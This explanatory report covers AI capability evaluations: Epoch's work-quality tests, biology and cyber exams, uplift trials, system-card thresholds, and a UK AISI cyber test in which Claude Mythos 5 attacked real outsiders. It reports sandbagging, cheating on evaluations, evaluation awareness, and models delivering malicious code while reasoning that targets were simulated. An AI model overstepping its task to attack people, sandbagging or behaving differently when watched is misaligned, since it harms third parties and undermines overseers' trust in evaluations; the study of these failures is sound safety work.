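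Progress is less even on work that requires an agent to find out what matters. The best agent passes 30.5% of an insurance test listed by Snorkel AI, in which the evidence is incomplete and scattered. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) covers fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best score on it was 12% in November. The benchmark was meant to be very hard for current models, so that score is weak evidence of how well they would do ordinary jobs in those fields.

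Epoch's tests are closer to an employer's decision, because the organisation judged the work by the standard it applies to its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. According to Hong and colleagues, if a person had submitted the work, the organisation would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every one of those tasks. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, was shown many charts in Epoch's style but produced one cluttered with too much information.

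In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard. The six included the top two models in Epoch's own index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so even the highest ranks there did not guarantee work that this employer would accept.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and they make the models look slightly worse than they are, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. A score of 65% on the other tasks doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the labour, since a person still has to find the faults, and the requirements that the models missed may be the hardest ones. A modest further improvement could therefore have a large effect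 once it makes the work on a task good enough that nobody needs to redo it.

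## What an exam score says about dangerous capability

Developers also have to decide whether a model has a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could enable serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Part of the evidence comes from tests much like exams. In biology, models answer questions about laboratory work, and experts rate plans that people make with a model's help. In cybersecurity, models attempt *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which they have to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Developers running these tests often hope to show what a model can't do, and exams are better suited to that than to showing what it can do, which is what an employer wants to know.

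### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Kane described the skills in a licensing exam as necessary but not sufficient, and that description also fits the skills in these tests. A model that can't answer basic questions about handling viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one, but even a model that can answer them may be of little use to somebody in a laboratory. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published a template for an "inability" argument, used to argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The argument forms part of a *safety case*, a structured explanation of why a system is safe in a particular setting.

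Suppose that a developer puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10% before testing it. Every dangerous model would pass the test, and so would 80% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and all of them pass, along with 720 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is therefore

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 12%

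A pass barely changes the estimate. A fail reduces it to zero, because all 180 models that fail are harmless.

A pass is alarming only if harmless models seldom pass the test. If only 5% of them did, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. A trial in which people do the work with a model's help comes closer to that standard than a multiple-choice exam, but it costs far more.

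A knowledge test also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every model passes, harmless or not, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. Contamination matters less here than on a licensing exam, because a leaked question can produce a false pass but is unlikely to produce a false fail.

### When a failed test proves little

The zero probability that a model is dangerous after it fails the exam depends on the assumption that every dangerous model passes. The table changes only that pass rate and keeps the other figures the same.

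| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 0% |
| 90% | 11% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 8% | 18% |

If one in ten dangerous models fails the exam, a fail only halves the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. If dangerous models fail as often as harmless ones, the result is not evidence either way, and if they fail more often, a fail should make the developer more worried.

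Capable models most commonly fail because the testers didn't get their best work. A poor prompt can cause this, as GPT-4's results on the CFA exam papers showed. For agents, the amount of computing matters too. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. An attacker who uses more computing than the tester did could therefore get results that the test had seemed to rule out. Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

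Refusals can also lower a model's score. This happened on several biology tests in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Anthropic's account of the new model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic therefore took those results from an earlier version without the safeguards that make the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could have on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

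A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, as a pupil might fail a placement test to stay in an easier class. The model would have to recognise the test and have some reason to look weaker than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits on the company's assessment: models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and they might recognise evaluations more often than it believes. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

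If a model misses easy questions and gets hard ones right, that is only weak evidence of sandbagging. The same pattern would look suspicious in a human candidate, but the order of difficulty can differ between models and people, as it did on the chemistry test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known exam of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. It asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for a model called Beam, says the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. The report also states the test's main limitation, which is that it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to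 carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Experts averaged 22.1% on the full test and 21.1% on the text-only questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Small differences in knowledge have a large effect on the score, because the test-taker has to select every correct answer to a question and no wrong ones. If each question had five statements to judge, a virologist who judged 74% of them correctly, independently of each other, would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵). A model would need to judge about 90% correctly to score 58%. The model's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it knows more than twice as much virology as a virologist. The format also makes lucky guesses rarer than on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

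Small score differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could reason before answering, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful.

Anthropic calls a VCT result notable if it matches the experts' average, but that threshold no longer separates the leading models. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores between 40% and 57% for the models in the card's comparison. All of them were far above the experts' average, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous capability in any of them.

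### Novices on paper and in the laboratory

Even a perfect exam score wouldn't show that someone without training could use the model's knowledge. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework, and named "novice uplift" as a concern.

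Access to language models greatly improves novices' scores on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on several sets of biology questions and coding tasks, including VCT. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times higher. On one coding task, the average score was 0.17 without models and 0.78 with them. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the group with models scored 0.53 and the group without them 0.58, a difference small enough to be chance.

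*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), by a group unconnected with the Epoch study, tested the question in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

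Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference across all participants either. The models came closest to helping with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

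Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Both predictions were too high, and so few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had little power to detect an effect. It had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if the models doubled the odds of completion, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. A non-significant result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if the models make no difference as if they double the odds (0.95/0.64), and about 3.5 times as likely as if they triple them (0.95/0.27). This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

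Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a language model. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. People with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

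The models do very well on biology tests but helped novices little. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The Oxford medical trial found a similar drop in performance when members of the public had to describe the case themselves. Some of the missing knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Both groups in the Hong study rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of their help, while those without became more convinced that models would have been useful.

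Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, which counts against the idea that people just needed to use them more. Better training might still have helped, since each participant had received only a four-hour introduction.

### What the trial says about later models

The models in the trial were roughly the generation before the one OpenAI had warned about. Participants could use o3 from the start, but GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's familiarity with them are changing.

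Some of the obstacles they observed look easier for a newer model to remove than others. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical recommendations, and better knowledge would presumably reduce those errors. Manual skill and the ability to recognize healthy cells are harder to get from a better text answer. The trial also made the work easier than it would be elsewhere, because participants had an equipped laboratory, attempted the tasks separately, some of them in simplified form, and did not have to obtain materials in secret. On the other hand, they could work only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks, so some of the participants who were further along might have finished with more time.

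Newer studies do find uplift, but they test it on written plans. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a trial on virology protocols, the written procedures for laboratory work. *Section 2* gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a protocol with four critical failures could still be useless, and a written score can't show whether a novice would notice the failures in the lab.

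For its September card, Anthropic commissioned an exercise in planning a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language model expert for 16 hours. Independent graders scored the specialists' teams slightly higher but couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

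Anthropic and the organisers conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise is only suggestive, because it had just five teams and all of them used the model. Seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model, but they were guessing, since they hadn't tried it that way. In the laboratory trial, people who were asked to make a similar guess without using the models grew more optimistic about them than the people who were using them.

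### How system cards weigh the evidence

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce world-leading experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

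Anthropic no longer tries to rule out danger at the lower threshold. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the notable level on VCT and on two long virology planning tasks, where it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a notable level of 0.80. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the threshold, so it assumes the model does and relies on safeguards such as filters, access controls and protection against theft. It considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. This is a sensible way to use a test that no longer distinguishes between models. If a pass can't establish danger and every leading model passes, the developer has to prepare for danger or find a better test.

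Anthropic plans to drop another of its automated biology tests because the scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of the test's ten cases, but given these doubts about the scoring, that result is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The evidence for the higher threshold comes mainly from experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated the result on two scales. Uplift runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Feasibility runs from 0, for fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a credible plan that a motivated expert could carry out largely as written. The biology experts gave a median uplift of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring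 fields. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4 for uplift.

These ratings have the weaknesses of any essay mark, and some of their own. The experts rated scenarios they had produced themselves, so they were marking their own work. Only three chemistry experts took part. Two gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, but neither shows how far apart the experts were. The 0 might come from a bad session, a stricter standard, or a real weakness that the other two missed.

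The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. Reviewers found the model very strong at summarising research but too optimistic about its plans, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught the errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's science fellows, who are not specialists in these threats, produced plans that were only marginally feasible. Anthropic concludes from such weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment and few novel ideas, that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts and doesn't cross the higher threshold.

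That conclusion is another inability argument, and it could fail in the same ways. A better prompt or a more skilled user might get more from the model. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be worse in the version without refusals, which most of the experts used.

In November 2026 the company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with it but asks what result would have led to a different one. In that card's graded biology exercise, the graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic had not made clear what result on either measure would be too high. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump at some point, when somebody works out how to get around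 the models' typical failures, and writes "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The criticism is fair, though a fixed number would have its own problems. Anthropic used the experts' average as its threshold for VCT, and its models exceeded it, but that didn't settle the question. It might be more useful to commit beforehand to which combination of results would change the decision, and to have graders who didn't take part in the exercise judge whether those results have occurred.

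OpenAI also sorts its models into levels. According to Notebookcheck, it lists GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, while the model's biological and chemical level remains High. A developer assigns a level on the evidence it has, so a level below Critical doesn't show that a model lacks Critical capabilities. Notebookcheck therefore goes too far when it takes the High level to mean that Astra can't yet create a novel virus or chemical threat entirely on its own.

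In cybersecurity, tests can come much closer to the real activity, because both the test and the attack take place on computers. UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges and simulations of multi-step attacks, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Completing such a simulation is far stronger evidence of dangerous capability than passing a knowledge test, although a simulated network may lack the defenders and surprises of a real one.

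### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

We can know what a model is able to do without knowing what it will do. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, on a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

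The model may have attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise, as it had said in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for UK AISI in a simulation without internet access. They recreated the moment before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

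With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run when it continued the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because the model attacked even though it gave the right answer when asked.

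Of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended partly on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, meaning reasoning that favors whatever allows the task to continue. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They can't confirm the cause without details of the model's training. Explicit reasoning about possible harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

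A written ethics exam would not detect this at all, because it tests judgment and Mythos 5 could give the right answers. Lawyers also undergo a character check, which covers their conduct. The equivalent for a model is to watch it work on a long, difficult task where breaking the rules would help.

The researchers did this with eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

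| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
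| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw obstacles, so its zero may reflect limited ability, and a stronger model with the same tendencies might go further. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, which is more reassuring if it would do the same outside a test.

A model's good conduct in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. It can become better at refusing harmful requests while becoming more willing to overstep on its own in pursuit of a permitted goal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. But in the simulations, where nobody asked for harm, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol.

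Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs it described its tool results as fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

The low figures for newer Claude models have the opposite problem, because a fall in attacks from one model to the next could come from better conduct or from being better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected this much more often. The commentator cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that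 the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic says little about how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
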